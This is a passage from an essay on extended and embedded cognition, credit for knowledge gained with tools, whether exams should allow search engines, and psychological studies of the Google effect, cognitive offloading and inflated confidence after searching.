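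Vaesen (2011), in *Knowledge without credit, exhibit 4*, argues against the credit condition itself. In his example, Sissi checks baggage with an X-ray scanner at an airport. The work is dull and inspectors' attention drifts, so the airport has installed scanners that now and then show a dangerous object that isn't there. Inspectors click on the image to find out whether it is false. Sissi used the old scanners too, and the abilities in her brain haven't changed since. One day she spots a real gun in a bag because the new scanner has kept her alert. With the old scanner, she would most likely have missed it. Vaesen holds that she knows there is a gun in the bag, but that the credit belongs to the scanner, or to whoever decided to install it.

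Vaesen accepts that Sissi deserves credit for her success if the scanner is literally part of her mind, because the abilities that explain it then include the scanner's. His argument uses a weaker idea, which he calls "ultralight", that human thinking depends heavily on outside resources, whether or not we call them cognitive. Wheeler points out that this describes embedded cognition. The case therefore threatens the credit condition only if the tool remains outside the mind. Even then, Wheeler thinks the case is untypical, because Vaesen stipulates that Sissi would probably have failed without the tool and that her own abilities stay the same. Someone who looks up a fact on a reliable website reads and judges what she finds, and could often have used much the same abilities to find it in a book.

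A shorter reply is that an inspector who stays alert by drinking coffee gets the credit for spotting a gun, and it is hard to see why she should lose it if a scanner keeps her alert instead, since she still recognises the gun herself. Wheeler's reply is also weaker for tools that reason. An AI assistant may give the doctor a dose that she couldn't have worked out, without improving her abilities, and these are the two features of Sissi's case that he calls artificial. If the doctor deserves credit for believing the right dose, she deserves it for choosing a reliable source and seeing that the answer was plausible, much as when she rings the pharmacist. Kotzee, in the same collection, would give a student credit for learning to use the technology correctly, however well it fits her mind. The reviewer takes this to mean that extended knowledge is a kind of knowing how, which conflicts with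 Clark and Chalmers's claim that Otto knows the street.

### The man who bought his memory

In a letter from about AD 63, Seneca makes fun of Calvisius Sabinus, a rich Roman whose memory was so bad that he forgot the names of Ulysses, Achilles and Priam. To seem learned, Sabinus bought one slave who knew Homer by heart, another who knew Hesiod, and one for each of the nine lyric poets, at 100,000 sesterces apiece. At dinner he kept them at the foot of his couch and asked them for verses to repeat, but he often broke down in the middle of a word. He believed that "what any member of his household knew, he himself knew also". Satellius, a hanger-on, told him that the same number of bookcases would have cost less. Satellius also urged him to take up wrestling, and when Sabinus protested that he was barely alive, reminded him how many healthy slaves he had.

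Wheeler thinks Sabinus was right that people deserve credit for what a cognitive resource does if, and only if, they own it, but wrong about what kind of ownership this requires. Sabinus owned the slaves as property, but the ownership that matters is functional integration, which means that the resource works together with the rest of a person's thinking in the right way. Wheeler adapts this from Rupert, who holds that a self owns a mental state if the state belongs to one of the mechanisms in that person's cognitive architecture. Rupert counts only mechanisms that persist, and these turn out to be in the body. Wheeler would also count temporary combinations of person and tool. A person who has integrated a resource therefore owns it and deserves credit for what it does, and knowledge requires such credit.

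The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews likes the proposal but asks what ownership adds to it. Philosophers already use integration to decide whether a tool is part of a mind. If ownership is just integration, Wheeler is only saying that Sabinus would know the poems if the slaves were part of his mind, which defenders of extended cognition already believed. Wheeler still has to explain why integration should earn credit.

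The difficulty is plainer if we imagine a more skilful Sabinus, whose slaves whisper each line the moment he wants it and who repeats it without a slip. He is now well integrated with his slaves, but most people would still give them the credit, because they did the memorising. Wheeler could reply that remembering a poem and having worked to learn it deserve different kinds of credit. That reply would work for Otto, because a notebook cannot deserve credit, but it works less well for Sabinus, whose slaves are people and know the poems themselves.

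Clark (2015), in *What "extended me" knows*, recognises a more general tension between treating a tool as part of the mind and crediting its user with knowledge. As a tool becomes more integrated, its user stops paying attention to it, so she seems less to be handling it with skill. Yet that skill seemed to be what earned her the credit. Clark answers that the brain constantly makes predictions and does some of the checking below the level of conscious thought. A person might then notice that her phone had given an odd answer without having set out to check it. Whether she would notice a wrong dose depends on how much she already knows about doses.

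### Having the facts and understanding them

Pritchard distinguishes understanding from knowledge. A person can know on an expert's word that a mathematical principle is true. To understand it, she must grasp why it is true and how its parts fit together, and be able to use it.

Otis could be right that he knew the facts on his cards and still not understand them. Wheeler assumes that correct answers take some understanding, and allows that Otis's understanding may have been in his brain all along. But whether correct answers take understanding depends on the questions. If the exam asked only for sentences from the textbook, it didn't test Opie's understanding either, since he might have learned them by rote. A question about a reaction that the textbook doesn't cover would have been a better test of both students' understanding, whichever theory of the mind is true.

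Sissi understood what a gun looks like on an X-ray before the airport changed its scanners, and the new ones only make her more likely to use that understanding. Even if Vaesen is right to deny her credit for the true belief, he has given no reason to think that the scanner replaces her understanding. The most generous verdict on Sabinus would credit him with knowing every line of Homer, but not with understanding the story, since the slaves supplied only the words. An AI assistant could also supply an explanation, but he would still have to follow it.

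### The argument for letting tools into exams

A respectable version of Otis's defence appears in *Thinking Beyond the Brain* (Wheeler, 2011), which begins with a comparison from sport. Swimming's governing body had declared that the sport was essentially about the athlete's physical performance, and after the 2009 World Championships it banned body-length suits that reduced drag. One could likewise say that education is about the learner's unaided mental performance, but that would mean banning every aid from exams, including pen and paper. Some exams already allow calculators, so examiners need a reason for allowing some aids and banning others, such as smartphones.

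A ban on artificial aids in exams is hard to justify if people are by nature users of tools, as Clark holds, because a search engine is then as natural to them as other ways of thinking. A defender of embedded cognition can say the same. Examiners could instead allow generic tools, such as a search engine that works alike for everybody, and ban the candidate's own phone with her notes on it, but Wheeler thinks extended cognition undermines this rule. A tool that suits its owner's habits and wishes is more plausibly part of her mind than a generic one, and the exam is presumably meant to test her mind. By this reasoning, the strongest case is for allowing the doctor's file of doses, which most examiners would want to keep out.

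Wheeler then concedes that an examiner may have reasons to test the brain alone, in which case she should ban tools. This is consistent with extended cognition, which says that thinking sometimes includes tools but can also take place wholly in the brain. Wheeler does want to hear the reasons, though. Finding the right information in time is now arguably more important than retaining it, so he would rather schools concentrated on educating people together with their tools. But how much finding matters compared with retaining is a factual question about work and life, which extended cognition doesn't settle. Someone who rejects the theory could still agree with Wheeler about schools.

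Palermos and Pritchard wrote *To Google, or Not to Google, During Exams* (2015) in response to a public quarrel. Mark Dawe, chief executive of the exam board OCR, had said that students should have access to Google in their GCSE and A-level exams (usually taken at about 16 and 18). Chris McGovern of the Campaign for Real Education called this "nonsense" and said that exams must test what children carry in their heads.

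In *Should Students Use the Web During Exams?*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, Palermos and Pritchard suggest that if thinking can include using hands and paper, it might include using a search engine too. They cite the psychologist Susan Goldin-Meadow, who had two groups of children memorise a list, solve a mathematical problem and then recall the list. She asked one group not to gesture during the problem, and that group did worse at recalling the list. She explains this by proposing that gesturing frees some of the brain's capacity for memory. Nobody would forbid students to gesture in an exam, or make them multiply 789 by 987 without paper.

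This argument has a gap, because a web page may contain the answer to an exam question, while hands and blank paper contain no chemistry or history. A student who multiplies on paper still has to know how to multiply. The experiment also shows only that gesturing helps people think, which anyone who believes in embedded cognition would expect.

Palermos and Pritchard conclude, cautiously, that information from a tool counts as knowledge only if the source is reliable and the user can notice when the source or the information looks wrong. Noticing this takes some understanding. They write that they don't really know that there are seven dimensions beyond space-time, whether they recall the claim or read it online, because they don't quite understand it. Since Pritchard elsewhere allows that people can know something just because someone told them, the understanding he requires here may be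 fairly slight. They say that before exams allow search engines, teachers must train students to search as efficiently as they remember, and search engines must become at least as reliable as brains. An exam board could arrange the training, but it could hardly make search engines that reliable.

### Teaching and testing people with their tools

In *Distributed learning*, Heersmink and Knight (2018) ask how schools could carry out Wheeler's suggestion. They want schools and universities to teach searching as a formal subject, ideally from primary school, together with intellectual virtues such as open-mindedness. An open-minded student might turn off personalised results, which tend to confirm what she already believes. An attentive one might install software that blocks social media while she works. Heersmink and Knight borrow a teaching method from the philosopher Heather Battaly, in which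 teachers explain a virtue, describe people who have it, and then give students practice in recognising and applying it.

They distinguish three situations in assessment. A student may use a tool as a crutch until she can manage without it, or as a lasting part of what she knows and can do. In the third situation, the examiner deliberately takes away a tool that she normally relies on, which they compare to knocking down a bridge to see how people get across. They see a promising start in the Danish school exams that let students use most of the internet but not message one another.

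Pritchard distinguishes two purposes of the temporary support that teachers call scaffolding. A teacher may write sums on a whiteboard until a child can do them in her head. She may also teach the child what adding and multiplying are, then train her to use a calculator for harder sums. Pritchard compares this second purpose to building a bridge, because the child and the calculator stay connected after the teacher's help ends, like the two sides of a gorge. He thinks a child taught the first way should ideally be tested without technology, while a test with the calculator could be best for a child taught the second way.

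Heersmink and Knight say that deciding which children should learn which way is partly a judgment about values. A society could leave all its arithmetic to devices and still want its children to do sums in their heads. Practical needs matter too, as Pritchard shows with British money. Until 1971 there were 12 pennies in a shilling and 20 shillings in a pound, and shoppers had no pocket calculators, so schools had good reason to drill mental arithmetic. Decimal coins and electronic tills removed much of that reason, and nobody had to change their mind about where thinking takes place.

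### What Pritchard thinks no tool can hold

Pritchard himself thinks the main intellectual aim of education is to develop intellectual character, which consists of virtues such as conscientiousness and open-mindedness, rather than to teach facts or skills. To test this, he imagines "neuromedia", technology so well integrated with the brain that its answers come to mind just as memories do. A person who wondered how many moons Saturn has would immediately seem to remember the answer. Schools could then stop teaching many facts, and perhaps foreign languages too, but Pritchard thinks they would still need to develop students' intellectual character.

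He gives several reasons for separating virtues from abilities. A prosecutor who doesn't care about the truth can have the ability to build a brilliant case against a defendant he thinks is innocent, but an intellectual virtue includes a love of truth. Better eyesight is always an improvement, but conscientiousness can become a vice when a person is too conscientious about trivial details. Virtues also guide how a person uses her other abilities, including what she inquires into and which resources she uses.

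Pritchard's main example is Sherlock Holmes and Dr Watson. At the scene of a crime, Watson sees an open window and a revolver on the mantelpiece. Holmes sees the same things and understands that someone has faked the scene. A device could give Watson far better eyesight, but Pritchard can't see how it could make him observant. If Holmes had the device, his character would still govern how he used it. Pritchard concludes that a tool can serve an intellectual virtue, or help a person acquire one, but can't replace it.

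Part of this follows from how Pritchard defines the virtues. If managing one's tools is by definition the work of the unaided person, no tool can do it. Heersmink and Knight mostly agree with him, but they think an extended virtue is "perhaps not impossible", and the student in their example has delegated some of her attentiveness to blocking software. Battaly, according to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, sees no reason why some extended processes couldn't count as virtues, although a virtue has to be stable and people often use a tool only briefly. An AI assistant that suggests what to ask next also does a little of the managing. Pritchard is more convincing about motivation, because a tool can remind a student to check a source, but she has to care whether the answer is true.

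He also describes a project in two Scottish prisons that combined a recorded introduction to philosophy with group discussion. He reports that over a couple of months the prisoners got better at explaining their reasoning, followed other people's reasoning more easily, and worked on hard problems for longer. This is encouraging, but it isn't strong evidence that teaching can improve intellectual character, because he was involved in the project and mentions no comparison group.

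If Pritchard is right, whether exams allow phones matters less than both sides suppose, because neither allowing nor banning them gives students character. His view also gives people a reason to memorise some things. He writes that an intellectually virtuous person makes sure she isn't too reliant on technology and can function adequately if it fails.

### What the examiner has to decide

Whether extended or embedded cognition is true does affect how we describe an exam. If extended cognition is true, an examiner who collects phones at the door may be removing part of some candidates' minds, and a candidate who then fails may have known the answers until she handed in her phone. If embedded cognition is true, the examiner has removed a tool, and the candidate never knew the answers that were only on her phone. The difference matters if the examiner bans phones solely because their contents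 aren't the candidate's own knowledge. Where extended cognition applies, that reason would no longer hold.

Most examiners have other reasons, which depend on the purpose of the test. A hospital that wants to know whether the doctor can prescribe during a computer failure should take her phone away, even if it is part of her mind, just as an optician covers one of a patient's eyes to test the other. If the hospital wants to know how safely she prescribes on an ordinary day, it should let her keep the phone, even if it is only a tool, just as driving examiners let candidates use a car. A hospital may well want to know both, and would then need more than one test.

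## What people remember when a tool keeps the information

If the hospital takes the doctor's phone away, how well she prescribes will depend on which doses she remembered while the phone stored them. In 2011 the psychologists Betsy Sparrow and Jenny Liu, together with Wegner, concluded in an influential *Science* paper that people tend to forget what they expect a computer to keep, and remember where to find it instead. Psychologists now call this the Google effect. The paper's four experiments test rather different claims. Later researchers have reproduced one of the results under certain conditions and failed to reproduce another.

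### Four experiments with trivia

Sparrow, Liu and Wegner first tested whether hard questions make people think of computers. Harvard students (46 or 69, as the published figures conflict) answered 16 easy yes-or-no trivia questions and 16 hard ones. After each set, they pressed a key to identify the colour of words shown in blue or red, while holding a six-digit number in mind. This version of the Stroop task is based on the assumption that a word connected with something already on people's minds will distract them from its colour and slow their response.

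After the easy questions, the students took an average of 603 milliseconds to respond to computer words and 559 to respond to general words, a gap of 44 milliseconds. After the hard questions, the averages were 712 and 591, a gap of 121. Sparrow and her colleagues reported separately that the average for the brand names Google and Yahoo rose from 638 milliseconds after easy questions to 818 after hard ones, while the average for the shop Target and the sportswear brand Nike rose only from 584 to 614.

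The second experiment tested memory. People read 40 trivia statements, such as "An ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain", and typed each one into a computer. Half of the people believed the computer would save what they typed, and the other half believed it would erase it. The experimenters also told half of each group to try to remember the statements. Everyone then wrote down as many statements as they could remember. Judging from the published statistics, 60 people took part.

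| Share of statements recalled | Expected the computer to erase them | Expected the computer to save them |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction to remember | 31% | 22% |
| Told to remember | 29% | 19% |

People who expected to lose the statements recalled about nine or ten percentage points more of them than those who did not. Telling people to remember the statements made no significant difference. The sample was small, and the overall comparison of the four groups barely reached the usual threshold for significance.

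The other two experiments were about access knowledge, or knowing where to find something. In the third, 28 people typed 30 statements into a computer. After each one, the computer displayed a message that the statement had been erased, saved, or saved in a folder with a generic name such as "FACTS" or "ITEMS". The experimenters then showed them all the statements again, with a name or date changed in half of them, and asked whether each was exactly what they had read. People judged 93% of the erased statements correctly, compared with 88% of those saved without a folder and 85% of those saved in one.

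The experimenters also asked whether the computer had saved or erased each statement. People were right about 61% to 66% of the saved statements and 51% of the erased ones. Sparrow and her colleagues took this to mean that people are better at remembering that information was saved than that it was erased. But the computer had saved two-thirds of the statements, and a tendency to answer "saved" when unsure could also have produced this pattern. When statements were saved in a named folder, people picked the right folder only 23% of the time.

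In the fourth experiment by Sparrow and her colleagues, 32 people expected the computer to save every statement in a named folder. They had ten minutes to write down the statements and recalled 23% of them. The experimenters then asked which folder held each statement, using prompts such as "the statement about the ostrich", and people named the right folder 49% of the time. Sparrow and her colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the folders, because people had prompts only when recalling folders. There were also only a few folder names, so people who remembered them could sometimes guess right.

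Sparrow and her colleagues therefore looked at which statements and folders people remembered together. Their percentages add up to 96.

| Share of all statements | Named the folder | Did not name the folder |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled the statement | 17% | 11% |
| Did not recall the statement | 30% | 38% |

They concluded that people remember where something is when they have forgotten what it was, and not when they know it. They based this on people naming the folder of a statement they had forgotten in 30% of cases, and recalling both the statement and its folder in only 17%. But people forgot far more statements than they recalled, so they had many more chances to name the folder of a forgotten one. It is fairer to compare how often they named the folder within each group, which was about 61% of the time for statements they recalled (17 out of 28) and about 44% for those they forgot (30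 out of 68). On these figures, people were more likely to remember the folder when they remembered the statement.

The experiment also had no erased statements for comparison, so it can't show that expecting to look something up makes people better at remembering where it is. It shows only that, with a prompt, people can often name the folder of a statement they can't recall unprompted. This ability is useful to the doctor who has forgotten a dose, but it isn't evidence that her memory has replaced the dose with its location.

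### Do hard questions make people think of Google?

The best-known failed replication concerns only the first experiment. Colin Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 social science experiments that had appeared in *Nature* and *Science*, including the colour-naming test. They tested 104 people, found no significant effect, then added 130 more. FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in an online record of replications, quotes the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed arising by chance as 0.26 in the first round and 0.45 in the two rounds together. Psychologists conventionally call a result significant when this probability is below 0.05.

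FORRT lists the replication by Camerer and colleagues as the study's only recorded one, and gives its outcome as "failed". That replication didn't test whether people remember saved information less well, so its result doesn't apply to the whole paper.

Sparrow objected to how Camerer and colleagues had repeated her experiment. They had shown each word twice in each block, and she thought the repetition would spoil the effect. They had also given people one six-digit number to remember for each block, whereas her students had a new number for every word. And they had used her original vocabulary from 2006, which she now considered out of date. These objections are reasonable, but Camerer and colleagues had asked for the original materials beforehand and had not received them.

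Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”*, met each of the objections. Student experimenters in Berlin tested 117 people in German. Each word appeared only once, with a new number before it. The computer words included "WLAN", "app" and "Spotify", and a separate group of 31 people had confirmed that these words made them think of the internet. The sample included students' relatives up to the age of 73, so Hesselmann limited the main analysis to the 89 people aged 44 or under, which he had not planned to do.

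After hard questions, these people took an average of 821 milliseconds to name the colour of computer words and 825 for general words. After easy questions, they took 901 and 830, so they were slower on computer words after easy questions rather than hard ones, the opposite of the prediction. Hesselmann calculated that his data were about five times as likely if there is no effect as if there is one. Including all 117 people raised that to nine times. When he asked what they would normally do about a hard question, 57 of the 78 who answered said they would look it up online, and even these people showed no effect. So people do turn to the internet when they don't know something, but the colour-naming test doesn't seem to detect it.

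Hesselmann also found problems in the original analysis. Sparrow and her colleagues didn't explain why they had singled out Google, Yahoo, Target and Nike, and each student saw each of those words only once in a block, so a few slow key presses could have produced the difference. The computer words may also have been rarer than the general words. People tend to respond more slowly to rare words, which could explain why the students were slower with the computer words after both sets of questions. Sparrow's team first told Camerer's team that they had tested 46 students and later said 69, but the published statistics don't quite fit either number. Given these problems and two failed replications, there is little reason left to believe the original result.

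### Do people forget what they have saved?

Other researchers also failed to reproduce the second result. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, describes a meeting of the Association for Psychological Science at which many researchers reported that people had not remembered deleted information better than saved information.

In 2021, the psychologists Schooler and Storm proposed that people stop trying to remember something only if they trust the computer to keep it. Before the main test, they gave everyone a practice phase, which showed some people that saving worked reliably and others that it didn't. The Google effect appeared only in the people who had seen saving work. Schooler and Storm found the effect again after reliable practice in a second experiment, which used trivia on ten topics.

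This condition is more convincing than most that researchers discover after a result has failed to replicate. Such conditions call for a little caution, because some difference between the successful and unsuccessful experiments will always turn up, but Schooler and Storm varied this one deliberately. It also makes sense, since nobody would rely on a file that might not be there. Other psychologists had also been getting large effects by first letting people use their saved lists.

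In other studies, Park (2022) explains, all participants write down a list of words so that the physical task is the same. The experimenters tell some people that they will have the list during the test and others that they won't, but nobody gets it. *The benefits and potential costs of cognitive offloading for retrospective information* reports the same general pattern, in which people who unexpectedly lose their notes do worse than people who relied on memory from the start.

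People remember fewer words from a list when they expect to have it during the test than when they know they won't. Kelly, Karimjee and colleagues (2025), in *Does expecting external memory support cost recognition memory?*, report that this difference is usually 0.80 standard deviations or more when people have to recall the words unprompted, which psychologists count as a large effect. They ran five experiments to test whether the difference is as large when people only have to recognise the words. Participants wrote down lists of 30 words, and in the first three rounds they had their lists during the test, so that they learned to trust them. They had no list in the last two rounds, and the experimenters warned them about this in only one of the two.

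The drop in memory performance was much smaller, at 0.28 standard deviations across the five experiments. In the last and largest one, with 118 people, participants recognised 75% of the words they had studied when they expected to have their list, and 81% when they knew they wouldn't. They also studied each word for less time when they expected to have the list, about 3.0 seconds instead of 3.3. The shorter study time explained only part of the drop in overall accuracy. So people who count on a list do seem to make less effort to learn, but something else must also reduce their accuracy.

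Kelly and colleagues also noticed that people hardly used their lists in a recognition test. In the first experiment, students who had the list in front of them identified only about 85% of the words on it, even though checking would have brought them close to 100%. They may have felt that recognising words was easy enough without help, which would have given them less reason to neglect learning them.

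The difference between recalling and recognising matters on a ward. A doctor who has lost her file will probably find it harder to recall a dose than to notice that a dose on a chart looks wrong. But spotting a wrong number is harder than picking out words from a list. Sparrow's third experiment is a little closer to the doctor's task, because the false statements differed from the true ones only in a name or a date. Saving the statements also reduced recognition by a fairly small amount in that experiment.

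Taking a screenshot or photograph also seems to harm memory for what is in it. In an experiment with visual art described in PsyPost's *Psychologists find smartphone screenshots can cause a profound degree of digital amnesia*, screenshots did more harm than photographs. Researchers quoted in the article had wondered whether photographs harm memory because aiming the camera distracts people. Taking a screenshot needs no aiming, so the result makes that explanation less likely. It fits the idea that people make less effort with what they have captured, but doesn't prove it.

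### Making it harder to look

In the experiments described so far, the researchers decided what the tool would keep. In everyday life, people choose how much to rely on a tool, and they tend to choose sensibly. In *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading*, Hu, Luo and Fleming (2019) found that people saved the word pairs that seemed hardest to them. In *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021) let people decide how much to look and how much to remember, and varied how easy it was to look.

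Three experiments each tested 172 students. In the first, students used a tablet to copy a pattern of 12 pictures of everyday objects by dragging the same pictures into an empty grid. They could not see the pattern and the grid at the same time. They could look at the pattern often and remember one or two pictures at a time, or look once and remember as many as possible. Half of the students could uncover the pattern immediately, while the other half had to wait two seconds each time.

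The wait made students look less often, an average of 2.3 times per pattern instead of 3.6. They took longer over each pattern, 55 seconds instead of 49, even after the researchers subtracted the waiting time, but they didn't make more mistakes.

After 20 patterns and some other tasks, the students took a surprise test in which they had to rebuild each pattern from memory, choosing from its 12 pictures and 12 new ones. Those who had been made to wait put 7.1 of the 12 pictures in the right place, compared with 5.9 for those who hadn't. Both groups remembered the pictures themselves well (10.9 and 10.6), so most of the loss was in remembering where each one went.

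Within each group, the students who looked most often remembered least, but this may be because people with good memories need fewer looks. The difference between the groups is better evidence that looking harms memory, because the students were randomly assigned to wait or not. Still, those who waited might have used the two seconds to rehearse what they had seen. Grinschgl and colleagues checked this statistically and found that the number of looks explained most of the benefit of waiting. They had not planned that analysis, but their third experiment controlled the number of looks directly.

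### When people know that a test is coming

In the second experiment, which used eight pictures per pattern, Grinschgl and colleagues warned half of the students about the memory test. Among students who could look without waiting, those who were warned looked 2.0 times per pattern instead of 2.5, and later placed 5.2 pictures correctly instead of 4.2. The warning helped students who had to wait by about as much, raising their score from 5.2 to 6.3. Warned students in both groups also spent a few seconds longer on each pattern. They seem to have understood that they would remember less if they relied on the screen.

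The third experiment used 12 pictures again, and nobody had to wait. Half of the students could look as often as they liked. The others could copy only one picture after each look, so they had to look at least 12 times. The researchers again warned half of each group.

| Pictures placed correctly, out of 12 | Free to choose how often to look | Had to look for every picture |
|---|---|---|
| Not warned of the test | 4.7 | 1.8 |
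| Warned of the test | 5.2 | 4.2 |

Students who had to look for every picture remembered very little if they weren't warned. This is the clearest evidence in the series that relying on a tool can itself weaken memory, because the researchers, not the students, decided how much the students relied on it. A warning more than doubled these students' score and brought it close to that of the students who could choose. They still had to look 12 times, so the number of looks doesn't by itself determine what a person will remember.

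The warning seems to have made a difference because participants spent longer on each pattern, about 45 seconds instead of 35. Carrying a single picture across the screen needs very little working memory, and they apparently used the rest of it, and the extra seconds, to learn the pattern.

Among the students who could choose, the warning had little effect this time. They looked as often as before, and their small gain in memory could have been due to chance. Grinschgl and colleagues draw no strong conclusion from this conflict with the second experiment, and they don't know why these students, unlike the others, didn't use their spare capacity. They suggest that carrying several pictures while studying the pattern may be tiring.

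In Sparrow's second experiment, telling people to remember the statements hadn't helped at all. This may be because the people in the saved group still believed the computer was keeping their statements, whereas Grinschgl's students knew their own memory would be tested. If this is right, telling the doctor that doses are important will do less for her memory than telling her she will have to give them without her phone.

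### What saving does for the next thing

Saving information seems to spare people effort now but weaken their memory later. It can also help them remember what they study next. Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone, of the University of California, Santa Cruz, had people study one file of words and then another. Scientific American reports that the first file held eight words, and that people either saved it or just closed it before opening the second. Those who had saved the first file remembered more of the second. Storm and Stone repeated this for six to eight rounds, with new words each time, according to *Electrophysiological correlates* (2021).

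The researchers think saving the first file helps people remember the second because it reduces interference between the two lists. A person who has only closed the first file has to keep its words in mind while studying the second, but a person who has saved it does not. Two results support this explanation. The benefit disappeared when the first file held just two words, too few to interfere much. In an experiment with 48 undergraduates, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information*, it also disappeared when participants had reason to think the saved file might not be there later.

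Trust therefore has the same role here as in Schooler and Storm's work on forgetting saved trivia. It lets people neglect what they have saved, so they remember that material less well but have more room for whatever comes next. The doctor could make good use of her memory by writing down one patient's details before she sees the next, provided she doesn't need the first patient's details again without her notes.

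### How much tools help while people have them

Even the people who remember least afterwards usually do better while they have the tool. Richmond (2024) writes that studies have consistently found that people perform better when they can offload information than when they rely on memory alone. In *Meta-analytic investigations of the effect of cognitive offloading on memory-based task performance*, Burnett and Richmond (2025) statistically combined the experiments on this question and found that tools helped more when people had to use them than when they could choose. One plausible reason is that people who can choose sometimes trust their memories when they shouldn't.

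Burnett and Richmond also found that people's scores vary less when they offload. The variation shrank more for adults than for children, and more for remembering to do something later than for remembering information from the past. This may mean that tools help people with poor memories most, though Richmond calls the evidence for that mixed. Scores can also bunch together because a test with a list in hand is so easy that almost everyone gets nearly everything right.

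These results concern how people perform with the tool. Grinschgl found that people remember less afterwards, and both effects can easily occur in the same person. Reminders may work similarly. *Relying on reminders could be weakening your memory skills* (Setionago, 2026) reports research in which reminders made future tasks easier to remember but may have given people less chance to learn to remember them unaided.

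### A meta-analysis of many different effects

*Google effects on memory* (Gong and Yang, 2024) combines 35 comparisons from 22 articles, with 30,889 participants aged 12 to 89, and finds what it calls a moderate effect. Despite its title, it covers more than the question Sparrow's second experiment raised, because it uses "Google effects" for a wide range of possible consequences of using the internet. Its comparisons include measures of mental load, behaviour, brain activity and "cognitive self-esteem", meaning how highly people rate their own memory and thinking. The research it classifies includes work on whether having a smartphone available disturbs working memory and whether people do worse in reading tests on a screen than on paper.

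The results differ widely, from 0.85 standard deviations in the opposite direction to 4.38 in the expected one. They also measure different things, so we can't use their average to estimate how much saving something reduces people's memory of it. The separate averages are a little more informative. Gong and Yang give 0.73 for mental load, 0.39 for behaviour and 0.91 for cognitive self-esteem, but they can't rule out an average of zero for brain activity or for the remaining group of cognitive measures. None of these groups consists only of memory tests for saved information.

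Gong and Yang also conclude that the effects are stronger on phones than on computers, and weaker in people who already know more. However, of the possible influences for which they report tests, only the region of the world was significant. The experiments by Schooler and Storm and by Kelly and colleagues are better evidence than Gong and Yang's average on the narrower question of whether people forget what they have saved.

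### From saved lists to AI assistants

Gong and Yang's articles all date from 2021 or earlier, before ChatGPT, and the other experiments used typed statements, word lists and pictures. In nearly all of them, people had read or handled every item that the tool would later keep. A doctor who asks an AI assistant for a dose may never see the rule or do the calculation, so she would probably remember less than if she had looked up the rule and applied it herself, but an experiment would have to compare the two.

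People generally remember a text better if they practise answering questions about it than if they reread it, which psychologists call the testing effect. The effect seems to depend on the effort of retrieving the answers, which an AI assistant could remove. In *Does Cognitive Offloading During Retrieval Practice Influence the Testing Effect?*, Warzog and Abel have designed an experiment to test whether using ChatGPT influences this effect. On the first day, participants read educational texts and then either reread them or answer short questions. Some answer without help, some may use ChatGPT, and some must use it. The next day, everyone takes a memory test without help.

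Warzog and Abel have described their design but have not yet reported results. The study has no group using a search engine, so it can show whether ChatGPT weakens the benefit of practice, but not whether ChatGPT is worse for memory than Google. The participants who must use ChatGPT will be especially informative, because those who may choose are likely to turn to it for the answers they can't remember, and a poor score the next day could reflect how little they knew before they asked.

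## Mistaking access to information for knowledge

Suppose the junior doctor sets aside an evening to memorise doses. She will skip the ones she thinks she knows. If her ward uses 50 drugs, and she believes she knows 40 of the doses but knows only 25, she will study ten and leave 15 gaps. She won't notice the gaps while she has her phone, because she will look those doses up without thinking much about it. Underrating herself would do less harm, since she would only waste time on doses she already knew.

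People need an accurate sense of what they know unaided to choose sensibly between memorising and looking up. Participants in Hu, Luo and Fleming's study relied on such a sense when they saved the word pairs that seemed hardest. Several experiments suggest that using a search engine distorts this sense, and newer ones test whether AI assistants do the same.

### Rating oneself after a search

In 2015 the psychologists Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil reported nine experiments on this mistake. They asked some people to search the web for explanations of everyday things, such as how a zip works, and did not let others use the web. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated matters, such as why cloudy nights are warmer. The people who had searched gave themselves higher ratings.

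The searchers rated themselves higher even when Fisher and his colleagues gave the other group the same explanations to read, so the difference did not come simply from reading good explanations. In case the searchers took the question to be about how well they could explain things with the web's help, one experiment had people answer by choosing among brain scans that showed more or less activity. The searchers chose more active brains for themselves. Ratings rose even when the search had failed to find an answer.

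Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, replicated the finding across four experiments. People who searched online for explanations rated their ability to explain higher than did people who read the same explanations without searching. Pictures on the web pages were not the reason for the difference.

A difference between two sets of ratings doesn't show which group was more accurate. Searching probably made people overrate their understanding rather than correcting an underestimate, because people tend to overrate their understanding of how things work even without the web, an error psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Still, it would be better to have people predict their score on a test and then take it.

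### Expecting to do well without Google

Adrian Ward, a marketing professor at the University of Texas at Austin who wrote his doctoral dissertation under Wegner, asked for such predictions in research he published in 2021. *We're Not as Smart as Google Makes Us Think We Are*, from the McCombs School of Business, reports that people answered ten general knowledge questions, either on their own or using online search. Ward then told them they would take a second test without outside sources, and asked how many questions they would get right. The people who had used Google expected to know significantly more.

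Looking up ten answers can hardly have improved anyone's general knowledge, so at least one group must have misjudged how well it would do without Google. According to the New Statesman (2022), the people who could use Google were more likely to overestimate this. They also agreed more readily that they were smart and had an unusually good memory.

Those statements belong to Ward's measure of cognitive self-esteem. Flanagin and Lew (2023) list its three parts as confidence in one's thinking, in one's memory, and in one's ability to find information through a transactive memory partner. Someone who has just found ten answers online has a fair reason to feel more confident in her ability to find information, but it is harder to see why she should feel more confident in her memory, since she got the answers from Google.

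### Why a fast answer can feel like a memory

In his dissertation, *One with the Cloud*, Ward (2013) proposes that people notice they are getting help when they use sources other than search engines. Someone who asks a friend has to find her and wait while she thinks of an answer. Finding a book may involve driving to the library, searching the catalogue and walking along the shelves. A search engine answers in a fraction of a second, often faster than people can search their own memories.

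Because searching is so quick, people also use it for things they believe they know but can't recall at the moment. Psychologists call this belief the feeling of knowing, and it is sometimes wrong. When the answer appears on the screen, people recognise it and conclude that they knew it all along, even if they could never have recalled it. In Wegner's terms, they now list themselves instead of Google as the source in their mental directory of who knows what.

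Ward tested the effect of speed with a version of Google that delayed its results by 25 seconds. The delay removed both the extra confidence and the high forecasts, according to the World Economic Forum's *How can the internet change our perception of our own intelligence?* (2021). People using the slow version could find the same answers, so the pleasure of getting questions right can't explain the whole effect. But a 25-second wait is irritating, and irritation alone may make people rate themselves lower.

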